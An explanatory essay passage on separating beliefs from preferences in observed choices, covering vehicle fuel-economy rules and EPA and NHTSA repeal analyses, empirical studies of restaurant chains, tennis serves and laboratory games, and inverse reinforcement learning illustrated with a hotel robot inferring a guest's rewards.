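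Gillingham and colleagues concluded that car buyers neglect fuel costs, which suggests that standards could help them, while Allcott and Knittel concluded that standards go too far. Yet both found that new facts about fuel economy did little to change what people bought or paid. Gillingham and colleagues assumed that buyers believed the new facts, so they took the weak response as a sign that buyers give fuel too little weight. Allcott and Knittel took the lack of response as a sign that missing facts weren't the problem. Both interpretations can be true of the same buyers, if they know what fuel costs but give it little thought. Whether that would justify a standard depends on whether those buyers would be grateful for it afterwards, which neither study could observe.

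### Savings that never arrive

The buyers may also be right and the engineers wrong. Suppose Nina believes that the efficient car will save her $700, and it really will, because she drives half as far as the engineers assumed. She makes the same choice as Maya and Leo:

| Buyer | Believed saving | Actual saving | Dislike of the car | Choice after accurate information | Effect of requiring the car |
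|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | $700 | $1,500 | $0 | Buys | +$500 |
| Leo | $1,500 | $1,500 | $800 | Declines | −$300 |
| Nina | $700 | $700 | $0 | Declines | −$300 |

We can use information to tell Maya apart from Leo and Nina, but not to tell Leo and Nina apart. The difference between Leo and Nina doesn't matter for judging the requirement, which costs each of them $300. It does matter to a manufacturer, who could win over Leo with a better engine, but not Nina.

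The best evidence that engineers overstate savings comes from houses. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) reports a randomised trial of the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest US programme for saving energy in homes, which pays for work such as insulation. The work cut energy use by 10% to 20%. But for every $100 spent, it saved about $50 of energy, while the engineering model had predicted savings of over $150.

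A household that refused to pay for this work would have seemed to ignore more than a third of the savings, but it would have been right to refuse. Fowlie and colleagues also checked whether people had taken some of the benefit as comfort by keeping their better-insulated homes warmer, and found no significant rise in indoor temperature.

Cars are a different case because laboratories measure their fuel use in standard tests, although the Hyundai and Kia ratings show that tests can go wrong too. An error in the cost estimates is more likely. Allcott and Knittel, whom EPA quotes on this point, say the large savings in regulators' analyses might not exist if the engineering models leave out some production costs or a loss of performance.

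### Two totals for one repeal

US regulators had to decide how to count fuel savings when they dismantled vehicle standards in 2025 and 2026. Without standards, new cars cost less to make but burn more fuel. Whether the repeal looks good for buyers therefore depends on how much of the extra fuel cost regulators count as a loss to them.

EPA's 2024 analysis counted all the fuel savings from its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. When EPA repealed the standards in February 2026, it did one calculation with the full cost of the extra fuel and another with only the first two and a half years of that cost. The table gives both results in billions of dollars for 2027 to 2055, at a 3% discount rate.

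| | Counting all extra fuel costs | Counting the first 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, mostly on making vehicles | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Costs, mostly fuel and other running costs | 1,470 | 500 |
| Net effect of the repeal | −180 | +790 |

Both columns use the same predictions of what manufacturers will build and what people will buy, and in both, buyers choose as if they looked only 2.5 years ahead. The left column treats buyers as Mayas, who overlook the later savings by mistake and would be glad to have them. The right column treats them as Leos, for whom some other feature of the car, such as performance, cancels out the later savings. The two totals differ by $970 billion, and no sales forecast could help to choose between them.

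EPA thinks both explanations are probably partly true and presents the totals as rough bounds. If a share s of the disputed fuel costs reflects mistakes, the repeal's net benefit is $790 billion − $970 billion × s, so the repeal leaves people worse off only if mistakes account for more than about 81% of those costs. At a discount rate of 7%, the repeal has a net benefit in both columns, of $89 billion and $600 billion. The same is true at 3% if oil prices are low. None of these totals includes pollution or climate damage.

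The right-hand column also has a weakness, because EPA assumed the hidden cost instead of measuring it. Its model of manufacturers holds vehicle performance constant, so it leaves out the sluggish engine that Leo dislikes. EPA admits that 2.5 years is at the low end of the published estimates. It relied partly on manufacturers, who have consistently told it that buyers will pay for two or three years of fuel savings. One commenter pointed out that the 2023 study by Leard and colleagues implies about seven years. EPA replied that the estimates vary too widely to favour any one study.

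EPA was less careful in its announcement, which said the repeal was saving Americans over $1.3 trillion. That figure is the top row of the table and leaves out the extra running costs. Neither total was the legal basis for the repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, EPA had concluded that the law gave it no authority to set vehicle standards to address climate change.

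An appendix to the 2025 proposal went further in inferring preferences from purchases, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The appendix included a prediction that some people would keep old, inefficient cars to avoid buying electric ones. The White House's regulatory office inserted it in the last days of the review, and it filled 30 of the analysis's 63 pages. EPA's final analysis doesn't include it.

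The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets separate fuel-economy standards, faced the same choice. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September 2026, says that earlier standards pushed manufacturers into designs that did not match market demand. Regulators had projected that new vehicles of model year 2031 would average 50.4 miles per gallon, but under this rule they expect only 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The government claims the change could save Americans $138 billion over five years, ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) reports.

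When NHTSA proposed the rule in December 2025, it published a main analysis and, in an appendix, an alternative. Only the alternative imposed what NHTSA called a revealed preference restriction, under which giving buyers more choice can never leave them worse off on balance. The restriction is correct for Leo and Nina, who each lose $300 when the government takes the ordinary car away. But it rules out Maya by assumption, because she gains $500 from losing an option. The restriction is consistent with any pattern of sales, as is Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, but only the restriction can fail a direct test, which it would if buyers changed their minds after learning the true savings.

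## Hamburger chains and tennis servers: games without assuming correct beliefs about rivals

A car buyer has to predict the price of gasoline, which doesn't depend on what the buyer does. A firm deciding whether to open a restaurant has to predict what its rival will do, while the rival tries to predict what the firm will do. Economists call this a *game*. The players' values are their payoffs, and their beliefs are about one another's choices.

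Suppose Dana runs a burger chain with one rival and is choosing which towns to open in. A town is less profitable for her if the rival opens there too. If Dana stays out of a town, we can't tell from that decision alone whether she is almost sure the rival will open there, or thinks it probably won't but expects to lose a lot of money if it does.

### Assuming equilibrium

Economists usually assume that the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the other players actually do. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, relax both assumptions and test them in the laboratory by recording people's choices and beliefs in the same games.

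Assuming that Dana's beliefs are correct removes the ambiguity. If the rival opens in 60% of towns of a certain kind, the researcher takes 60% as Dana's belief about those towns and attributes the rest of her behaviour to her payoffs. This applies *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, to a rival's choices.

The assumption of correct beliefs is most plausible for firms that have competed for years and have seen what their rivals do. But *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) gives reasons why beliefs may be wrong. To predict what a rival will do, a firm has to work out what the rival knows and expects, which is hard. A game may also have several equilibria. If a town has room for only one burger restaurant, "Dana opens and the rival stays out" is an equilibrium,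 and so is the reverse. Each firm may expect the equilibrium in which it opens, and then both open.

### What differences in beliefs reveal

A researcher can learn something about Dana's beliefs without assuming that they are correct. The researcher needs a variable that affects the rival's decision but doesn't directly affect Dana's profits, such as the distance from a town to the rival's depot. The rival can supply towns near its depot more cheaply, so it opens in them more often. Dana has her own depot elsewhere, so the distance to the rival's depot matters to her only because it helps her predict what the rival will do. This assumption is an exclusion restriction, like the one Wiswall and Zafar needed for their salary figures.

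Suppose the researcher has watched Dana choose in many towns. A standard formula, called softmax or logit, converts the share of towns where she opens into an index of how attractive those towns look to her. If B is her believed chance that the rival will open, then

index = a − b × B

where a is the appeal of a town without the rival and b is how much of that appeal the rival's presence would take away. Two of the many possible explanations of her choices are:

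| Distance from the rival's depot | Dana opens in | Index | Her belief if a = 2 and b = 3 | Her belief if a = 1.7 and b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 80% | 1.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Middling | 69% | 0.8 | 40% | 60% |
| Near | 55% | 0.2 | 60% | 100% |

Dana's choices fit two explanations equally well. Either she fears competition and her beliefs vary only moderately between towns, or she fears it half as much and her beliefs vary twice as much.

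The explanations do agree about one thing. Between far and near towns, the index falls by 1.2, which must equal b times the rise in her belief. Between far and middling towns it falls by 0.6, which must equal b times the rise in belief over that part of the range. Dividing one equation by the other removes b:

[B(middling) − B(far)] / [B(near) − B(far)] = 0.6 / 1.2 = 1/2

So Dana's choices reveal that her belief about middling towns is halfway between her beliefs about far and near ones, whatever her payoffs are.

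The researcher can now compare this with what the rival does. Suppose the rival opens in 20% of far towns, 60% of middling ones and 80% of near ones. The rise from far to middling is 40 of the total 60 points, or two thirds. Correct beliefs would have the same ratio, so Dana's beliefs are wrong somewhere. With real data the researcher must allow for sampling error. The ratio inferred from Dana's choices also depends slightly on the formula. It would be 0.49 if the researcher assumed that the unobserved influences on Dana followed a normal distribution instead of the one behind softmax.

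The test can miss large mistakes. If Dana believed that the rival would open in 30%, 50% and 60% of the three kinds of town, her ratio would be two thirds, which matches the true one. She would pass the test, although her beliefs would vary only half as much as they should. The test can't detect an error that multiplies the gaps between a person's beliefs by the same factor, or shifts all the beliefs by the same amount.

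### Fixing the levels

To find Dana's actual beliefs, the researcher has to fix two more numbers, and the usual way is to assume that she is right about two kinds of town. The answer depends on which two:

| Towns where Dana is assumed to be right | a | b | Her belief about the remaining towns | Actual rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far and middling | 1.7 | 1.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Far and near | 1.8 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
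| Middling and near | 2.6 | 3 | 40% | 20% |

The estimated harm from competition doubles from the top row to the bottom one. The rows also imply different responses if Dana learned the rival's true rates. In the top row, she would open in 62% of near towns instead of 55%, and nothing else would change. In the bottom row, she would open in 88% of far towns instead of 80%. An information experiment could therefore distinguish between the rows, if it were possible to run one on a restaurant chain.

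### McDonald's and Burger King

McDonald's had the British market for counter-service burgers almost to itself until 1990, when Burger King began converting restaurants it had taken over from the Wimpy chain. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, studied the competition that followed, using the number of stores each chain had in local markets.

According to Aguirregabiria, Burger King's store openings barely responded to the number of McDonald's stores in a market, while McDonald's did respond to Burger King's stores. Standard models that assume equilibrium can't explain this. Burger King seemed either not to mind having a McDonald's nearby or not to consider where McDonald's would be.

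Aguirregabiria and Magesan used the rival's number of stores in the previous year as their exclusion restriction. Opening a store costs much more than keeping one open, so last year's stores are a good guide to this year's. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) reports that a US market with a McDonald's still has one three years later 95% of the time. But a McDonald's takes customers from Burger King this year only if it is open this year. So last year's McDonald's stores should affect Burger King's decisions only through its beliefs.

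Economists already needed a variable of this kind, even when they assumed equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and Jeon explain in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (2018) that a researcher can't measure how much competition hurts a firm without a variable that affects the rival's choices but doesn't directly affect the firm's own profits. Aguirregabiria and Magesan use the same assumption to test beliefs as well.

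Aguirregabiria and Magesan's model is more complicated than Dana's, because stores last for years and each chain has to predict the rival's future stores as well as its present ones, but the principle is the same. They test whether beliefs are correct without measuring payoffs. To find the beliefs themselves, they also assume that each chain's beliefs are correct in markets close to the rival's existing stores. This is plausible, because an expansion into the next town is easier to foresee than one across the country, but the table above shows how much can depend on such an assumption. A researcher with access to the managers could instead ask them for their beliefs in a few markets.

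They found strong evidence that beliefs were wrong. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) identifies Burger King as the chain with biased beliefs. It also reports that assuming correct beliefs made the estimated effects of competition much too small.

Suppose Dana's b is really 3, but she has noticed so little about her rival that she expects it to open in 40% of far towns and 50% of near ones, when the true figures are 20% and 80%. Her index falls by only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 between far and near towns. A researcher who assumes that she knows the true figures divides 0.3 by 0.6, puts b at 0.5, and so mistakes her ignorance about the rival for weak concern about competition.

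The distinction would matter for predicting Burger King's behaviour. Learning of McDonald's plans would lead Burger King to open in different places if it minded competition but hadn't foreseen those plans, but would change nothing if it didn't mind competition.

### Stores as market research

The study's weak point is the claim that McDonald's presence in a town last year has no bearing on Burger King's profits. McDonald's is known for its research into locations, and competitors watch where it opens. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* quotes a newspaper's remark that rivals had placed themselves beside McDonald's to benefit from that research. Burger King may therefore see an existing McDonald's both as a competitor and as a sign that the town has many hungry customers.

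Consistent with this, Toivanen and Waterson (2001) found that in UK data for 1991 to 1995, both chains were more likely to enter a market if the rival was already there. Fixed differences between markets explained little of this pattern.

When a firm learns about demand from a rival's stores, its beliefs about the rival can look wrong even if they are correct. Suppose b is 2, and Dana correctly expects the rival to be open in 20% of towns where it had no store last year and 80% of towns where it had one. The expected competition lowers her index by 1.2 in towns with a store. But if the store also signals good demand, which raises her index by 1, the index falls by only 0.2. A researcher who knows that b is 2 but ignores the signal will conclude that Dana thinks the rival is only 10 percentage points more likely to be open where it already had a store, instead of 60.

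So the evidence that Burger King's beliefs were wrong depends on how well the researchers controlled for what the presence of a McDonald's indicates about a town, though this doesn't show that the beliefs were correct. The distance to a rival's depot would be a safer variable because it is only weakly related to local demand, unless the rival put the depot near its best markets.

### KFC's opening hours

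Another method doesn't need such a variable. Xie (2018), in *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium*, studied whether KFC and McDonald's restaurants in China stayed open 24 hours. The two chains often have different numbers of restaurants in a market. If KFC has two and McDonald's has one, KFC has three options, which are to keep none, one or both of its restaurants open all night, while McDonald's has two.

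The researcher can then get two indices from KFC's choices, one for opening a single restaurant all night and one for opening both. Both indices depend on the same belief about McDonald's. With two equations and one unknown belief, the researcher can eliminate the belief and learn something about the payoffs. Markets where the chains have different numbers of restaurants provide more equations.

Xie rejected the hypothesis that KFC's beliefs about McDonald's were correct. Staying open all night was more attractive to each chain if the other did so too, and in some markets this effect was significantly larger once Xie allowed KFC's beliefs to be wrong. The method assumes that payoffs are comparable across markets with different numbers of restaurants. A chain has more restaurants where business is good, so Xie has to correct for that.

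### When the payoffs are known

Sometimes the researcher knows the payoffs and can work out the beliefs from them. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe studies of the Texas electricity market by Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller, who had data on each firm's generating costs and could calculate its most profitable bid, given what the others were doing. Large firms bid close to it. Small firms asked too much for extra power and so sold little of it, even when selling more would have been profitable. These mistakes caused more waste than the large firms' market power did.

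A bad bid can come from a wrong belief about the other bidders or from failing to work out the best response to a correct belief. After interviewing traders, Hortaçsu and Puller concluded that small firms made mistakes because they couldn't afford skilled bidding departments, but lacking such a department could cause either problem.

The goal is simpler in professional tennis, where the server wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) gave the server a payoff of 1 for winning a *service game*, the series of points in which one player serves, and 0 for losing it. They used volunteers' records of whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

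A server who always chose the same direction would be easy to predict, so good servers vary their direction. In equilibrium, every direction a server uses must give the same chance of winning, or the server could do better by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues estimated from the results how often each direction succeeded for a particular server against a particular receiver. They let this success rate depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves, since repeating a movement may make it more accurate but also easier to return.

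For most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, the serve directions did not give equal chances of winning. They calculated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing the best direction. A player who wins 55% of points wins about 62% of service games, so small advantages on each point add up.

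### Recovering a server's beliefs

Suppose a server wins 60% of points serving left and 70% serving right, but uses both equally often. If he cares only about winning and chooses sensibly, he must think the two directions are equally good. Anderson and colleagues apply this reasoning to every situation in a service game, looking for the beliefs about success that would make a player's actual serves the best choice.

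Anderson and colleagues tried three assumptions about the player's goal, which were winning the current serve, the current point or the whole service game. Assuming that players try to win the point usually fitted best, and their serves were then almost the best possible given their estimated beliefs. If players were trying to win the whole game, they would have to be implausibly pessimistic about their chances. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players serve badly mainly because they misjudge their own and the receiver's strengths, not because they fail to act on their beliefs.

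The method partly builds this conclusion in, because it looks for beliefs that make the serves sensible. If a player serves to the left on important points out of habit, the habit will show up as a belief that the left is better. The data do limit what beliefs can explain, since the three versions did not fit equally well. But the recovered beliefs also change with the assumed goal, even in a sport where everyone agrees on the goal.

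A server may have other goals too, such as enjoying an ace or saving his shoulder for the fifth set. He may also know that his opponent will adapt. The figure of 91.5% assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before, but he would soon notice if Nadal became predictable. A server who holds back his best serve for that reason isn't mistaken about how good it is. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend that players adopt the calculated strategy. They also worked out less predictable strategies that are harder for a receiver to detect, and these still improved significantly on actual play.

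The estimated gain could also be due partly to chance. The data include only 346 of Nadal's service games against Djokovic, and picking the best of many noisy estimates exaggerates the gain. Anderson and colleagues repeated the calculation with many sets of success rates that were consistent with the data, and still found a gain.

Other researchers have found that tennis players do much better. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders could not reject the hypothesis that left and right serves had equal chances of winning. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, found in nearly half a million serves that men's winning rates were very close to what the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues say their result differs largely because they allow for the effect of previous serves. If that is right, the players' mistakes are about how one serve affects the next,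 which comparing overall winning rates for left and right would not reveal.

### Games in the laboratory

An experimenter can set how much money players receive, but not how they value the outcomes. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone who offers $5 may like fairness, or may be selfish and expect a smaller offer to be rejected. Charles Manski used this game in 2002 to show that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, even though everyone knows how much money is at stake.

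According to Aguirregabiria and Xie, experimenters have usually separated beliefs from values in one of two ways. Some assume that people value only their own money and infer beliefs from the choices. Others assume that beliefs are correct and infer how people value money. Each assumption gives misleading results when it is wrong.

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, asked players directly for their beliefs as they played a game repeatedly, using a scoring rule to pay them for accurate predictions of their opponent. Earlier researchers had used stand-ins for these beliefs, usually calculated from the opponent's past moves. The players' stated beliefs were very different from the stand-ins, and using them greatly changed the estimates of how people learn. A model based on stated beliefs also explained the choices better than two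 rival learning models.

Asking players for their beliefs can change how they play, however. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that paying people for predictions changed their play in early rounds when one option had a much larger possible payoff than the other. Asking them which move they expected, without payment, had no such effect. They also found that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves could predict play better than stated beliefs, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result. A player who has to state a probability may think harder about the opponent than one who only has to move, so the researcher may be measuring a belief that the question helped create.

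Aguirregabiria and Xie avoid asking players what they believe. They point out that an experimenter can create an exclusion restriction by changing one player's payoffs and leaving the other's alone. If the other player's choices change, that player's beliefs must have changed.

They applied this to an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt with 50 students at the University of Virginia. Each of two players secretly picked one of two options. The second player always got 80 cents if the picks differed and 40 cents if they matched. The first player's reward for matching on one of the options ranged from 44 cents to $3.20. Second players' choices changed with that reward, even though their own payoffs stayed the same.

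The symmetry of the second player's payoffs makes the test stronger. Whatever money is worth to her, she is indifferent between her two options when she thinks the first player is equally likely to choose either of his. Her index is therefore a constant times the distance of her belief from 50%, and two versions of the game are enough for a test. Suppose first players choose the better-paid option 70% of the time in one version and 90% in another. The distance from 50% doubles from 20 points to 40, so the index should also double. If second players make the better reply 65% of the time in the first version, they should make it about 77% of the time in the second.

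Aguirregabiria and Xie found that players in this experiment predicted their opponents correctly, though with only 25 people in each role, the test could have missed moderate errors. They found errors in a different game, in which a group gained if enough of its members cooperated. Players overestimated the chance of success when cooperation was difficult and underestimated it when it was easy. The estimated value of money rose faster and faster for small sums and then more slowly for larger ones, a shape that the usual formulas don't allow.

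The experimenter can also avoid assuming a formula such as softmax. Aguirregabiria and Xie suggest giving each player a random bonus, such as extra marks on a course, for choosing one of the options. The bonus at which half the players choose that option measures how unattractive the option is without a bonus. This works because the bonus doesn't depend on the opponent, who isn't told about it.

These designs give the researcher an exclusion restriction that data on restaurant chains could not provide. But changing one player's prize may change the other's preferences as well as her beliefs. If she can win only 80 cents and resents an opponent who can win $3.20, she may accept a lower chance of winning to reduce his.

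### New markets and old ones

Aguirregabiria argues that wrong beliefs are most likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. Several of the field studies fit this pattern. Burger King was new to counter service in Britain, and Western fast food was changing quickly in China. In Texas, the small electricity firms' bidding improved by about 10% a year. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao studied American telephone companies after a 1996 law let them enter one another's markets. They estimated that managers were better at anticipating competitors in 2002 than in 1998, partly because the worst at it had gone out of business.

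A researcher can use this by assuming correct beliefs only after a market has settled. Suppose that after ten years Dana has learned that her rival opens in 20% of far towns, 60% of middling ones and 80% of near ones, and that her indices are now 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. These fit a = 2 and b = 2. If her payoffs haven't changed, her early indices of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 imply that in those years she expected the rival to open in 30%, 60% and 90% of such towns.

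Aguirregabiria and Jeon cite two recent studies that use this approach. The approach depends on payoffs staying the same while beliefs improve, but markets new enough to confuse firms are often growing. If burgers were less popular in Dana's early years, so that a was 1.8, the same choices would mean that she had expected the rival in 20%, 50% and 80% of the towns, and had been wrong only about the middling ones.

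## Learning rewards from a person who misunderstands the environment

Two doors lead out of a hotel lobby, one of them to a café. Iris, a new guest, is about to pick one. The hotel's robot guide has watched many guests like her and can predict that she will take the left door 73% of the time. Those are odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, is 1. The café is actually on the right. Her behaviour fits at least two explanations:

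- Iris values the café at 2 and thinks it is 75% likely to be on the left and 25% likely to be on the right. The left door is therefore worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her, and the right door 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
- Iris knows the café is on the right and values it at −1, perhaps because she hates the noise. The left door is worth 0 to her, and the right door −1.

Under both explanations, the left door is worth 1 more to her than the right one, and in the choice rule most researchers in this field use, that difference equals the log-odds of her choosing it. The robot can predict her choice without knowing which explanation is true, but it can't tell whether to take her to the café. If it told her where the café was, she would take the right door 88% of the time under the first explanation and still go left 73% of the time under the second.

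### Rewards, beliefs and noise

Most behaviour is a chain of choices, each of which affects what the person can do next. Researchers describe such a chain as a *Markov decision process*. The person is in some situation, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. (Computer scientists call the situations "states", but they are not the states of earlier sections.) The worth of action a in situation s is

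Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′), summed over the situations s′ that might come next.

The *reward function* r corresponds to utility, and the *transition model* p represents the person's beliefs about where each action leads. The *discount factor* β is below 1, so later rewards count for less, and V(s′) is what the person expects to gain from s′ onwards. As in expected utility, beliefs affect choices only through their products with values.

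In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer supplies the rewards and a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is much harder to write down the right rewards for cleaning a table. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function from someone's behavior. Economists had been doing nearly the same thing since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

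Both fields usually assume the *softmax* rule, under which the chance of taking action a in situation s is

exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), summed over all the available actions b.

People who follow the softmax rule are more likely to take better actions, but they don't always take the best one. Economists attribute the variation to influences that the person can see and the researcher can't. Machine learning researchers often treat it as random slips or as a taste for varied behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' version and the taste-for-variety version predict exactly the same behaviour. Researchers also use the softmax rule when people judge behaviour instead of acting, for example by picking the better of two answers.

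A small problem with 10 situations and 4 actions already has far more unknowns than observations:

| Quantity | How many |
|---|---|
| Choice probabilities the robot can observe (3 per situation, since the four add up to 1) | 30 |
| Unknown rewards | 40 |
| Unknown transition beliefs (9 for each of the 40 actions) | 360 |
| Unknown discount factor | 1 |

Watching for longer makes the 30 observed numbers more precise, but it doesn't add to them.

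### The café or the corridor

Suppose the robot somehow learns Iris's beliefs and her discount factor. It still has 40 unknown rewards and only 30 observations.

Say that the café is now behind the left door, that Iris knows this, and that she again goes left with log-odds of 1. She may value the café at 1. Or she may not care about coffee and simply enjoy the corridor behind the left door, which has a view of the garden, at 1. She would behave the same way in both cases. In general, a researcher can pick any number Φ(s) for each situation, called its *potential*, and replace the rewards with

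r(s,a) + β × Σ p(s′|s,a) · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

An action that leads to the café gains extra reward equal to the café's potential, and Iris loses the same amount when she gets there. If the café's potential is 1, the left door becomes worth 1 and the café's own reward falls from 1 to 0. Each gain cancels with the matching loss, so her choices don't change. Ng and two colleagues described this in 1999 as *reward shaping*.

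According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left when the beliefs and the discount factor are known. The ten missing numbers are the ten potentials, one for each situation.

Reward shaping is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the hotel moves the café to the right and Iris sees the sign. She will go right 73% of the time if she likes the café, and left 73% of the time if she likes the corridor. Rawat and Rust describe another example with a simulated four-legged "ant". One learning method produced a reward that depended on how the ant's body had worked during training, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method, designed to separate the reward from the potentials, produced a reward that the ant could use to learn to crawl with the two legs disabled.

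Kang lists four conditions for the second method to recover the true reward. Two of them are that every action has a certain outcome and that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. For Iris, the condition on rewards rules out any liking for the corridor, so she must want the café.

Economists usually fix the potentials by treating the reward of one action in each situation as known. This is sometimes reasonable. Someone who gives up on a serialised story gets nothing more from it, so a researcher can set the reward for stopping to zero. Often, though, the researcher sets an action's reward to zero without such a reason. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward function will still fit any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because predictions for a changed environment may be wrong. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's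 point matters more to anyone who wants to use the reward elsewhere. If the robot sets the reward for sitting in the café to zero, it must conclude that Iris likes the corridor.

### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

So far Iris has chosen sensibly, given her beliefs. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, include all such failings, along with false beliefs, in a *planner*, their term for a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. They model a person as a planner paired with a reward function.

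If the planner can be anything, behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into exactly what the person did. A cautious machine can't find a safe course of action either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists normally deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. If Iris always goes left, these include:

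- She wants nothing, and her planner goes left whatever the reward.
- She wants to go left for its own sake, and her planner always picks the best action.
- She wants not to go left, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Each of these programs needs little more than a description of what she does. A sensible explanation, such as that she likes the café but has a poor sense of direction, is longer because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. Any sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same length, as when she hates the café and her planner aims for whatever she hates. Unlike the ambiguity about the corridor, this one remains even if the robot watches her in every possible hotel.

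One objection is that nobody has shown the sensible pair to be longer than a description of the behaviour. If goals and failings produce people's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may itself use them, and the sensible pair would then be as short as any. Defenders answer that nobody has found a simple way to infer people's mistakes from their behaviour. This gives reason for doubt but isn't a proof, so this part of the argument remains open.

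Another objection is that every theory in physics also has a twin with two cancelling errors, and physicists have no trouble preferring the original. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference if they always predict the same data. The choice does matter for goals, since a robot that got Iris's preferences backwards would keep her away from a café she likes. This explains why the choice matters, but not why we can't just pick the simpler account, since the cancelling errors take a few extra symbols to write. The problem with picking the simpler one is that a difference of a few symbols can depend on the programming language.

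Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't learn from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people tend to get what they want would rule out the perverse planner, for instance. But such assumptions have to be fairly detailed. A programmer can easily ban the planner that ignores rewards, but that ban would still allow a planner that responds to rewards in only one situation, which is nearly as bad.

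### A slightly wrong map

Most researchers avoid these extremes by assuming softmax choice and a particular transition model. They then have to consider how wrong the inferred reward will be if the person's beliefs differ from that model.

Suppose Iris values the café at 5 and thinks it 51% likely to be on the left. The left door is worth 2.55 to her and the right door 2.45, so her log-odds of choosing the left door are 0.1. If the robot assumes she thinks it 49% likely, it will infer that the café is worth 0.1 / (0.49 − 0.51) = −5 to her. An error of two percentage points makes the robot mistake a strong liking for an equally strong dislike. The same error would hardly matter if she were nearly certain. If she values the café at 1 and thinks it 95% likely to be on the left, and the robot assumes 93%, it will infer a value of 1.05.

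Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that errors like the first are possible in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, where the rewards are opposite. For the standard choice rules, if the assumed transition model differs at all from the person's own, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the person's true reward. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

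A tiny error in the discount factor β can also have a large effect. If β is 0.9, a reward function may include an extra 900 now and a deduction of 1,000 one step later without affecting behaviour, because the two cancel. If β is really 0.91, they lower the person's total discounted reward by 10. The amounts can be of any size, and the loss grows in proportion to them.

Skalse and Abate also show that when a machine infers a reward correctly in one environment and then uses it in another, the inferred reward can, in the worst case, be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. In the example of the hotel that moved its café, a robot that infers that Iris likes the corridor will predict the opposite of what she does.

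Under the softmax rule, misjudging how noisy a person's choices are is harmless, because it makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The assumption that people always choose perfectly, however, allows no error of any kind.

These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show that typical errors are large. They also allow the reward to depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself, which lets more rival explanations fit the same choices. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A better account of someone's beliefs is therefore probably still useful, though a nearly correct one isn't guaranteed to be good enough.

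### Tasks with a known reward

The robot can learn Iris's beliefs by watching her do something whose reward it already knows. Suppose the hotel asks her to collect a parcel from the café, and the robot knows that this is worth 2 to her. If she goes left with log-odds of 1, then 2 × (chance of left − chance of right) = 1, so she must think the café is 75% likely to be on the left. If her log-odds of going left are −0.5 when she has no errand, the robot can then infer that she values the café itself at −1.

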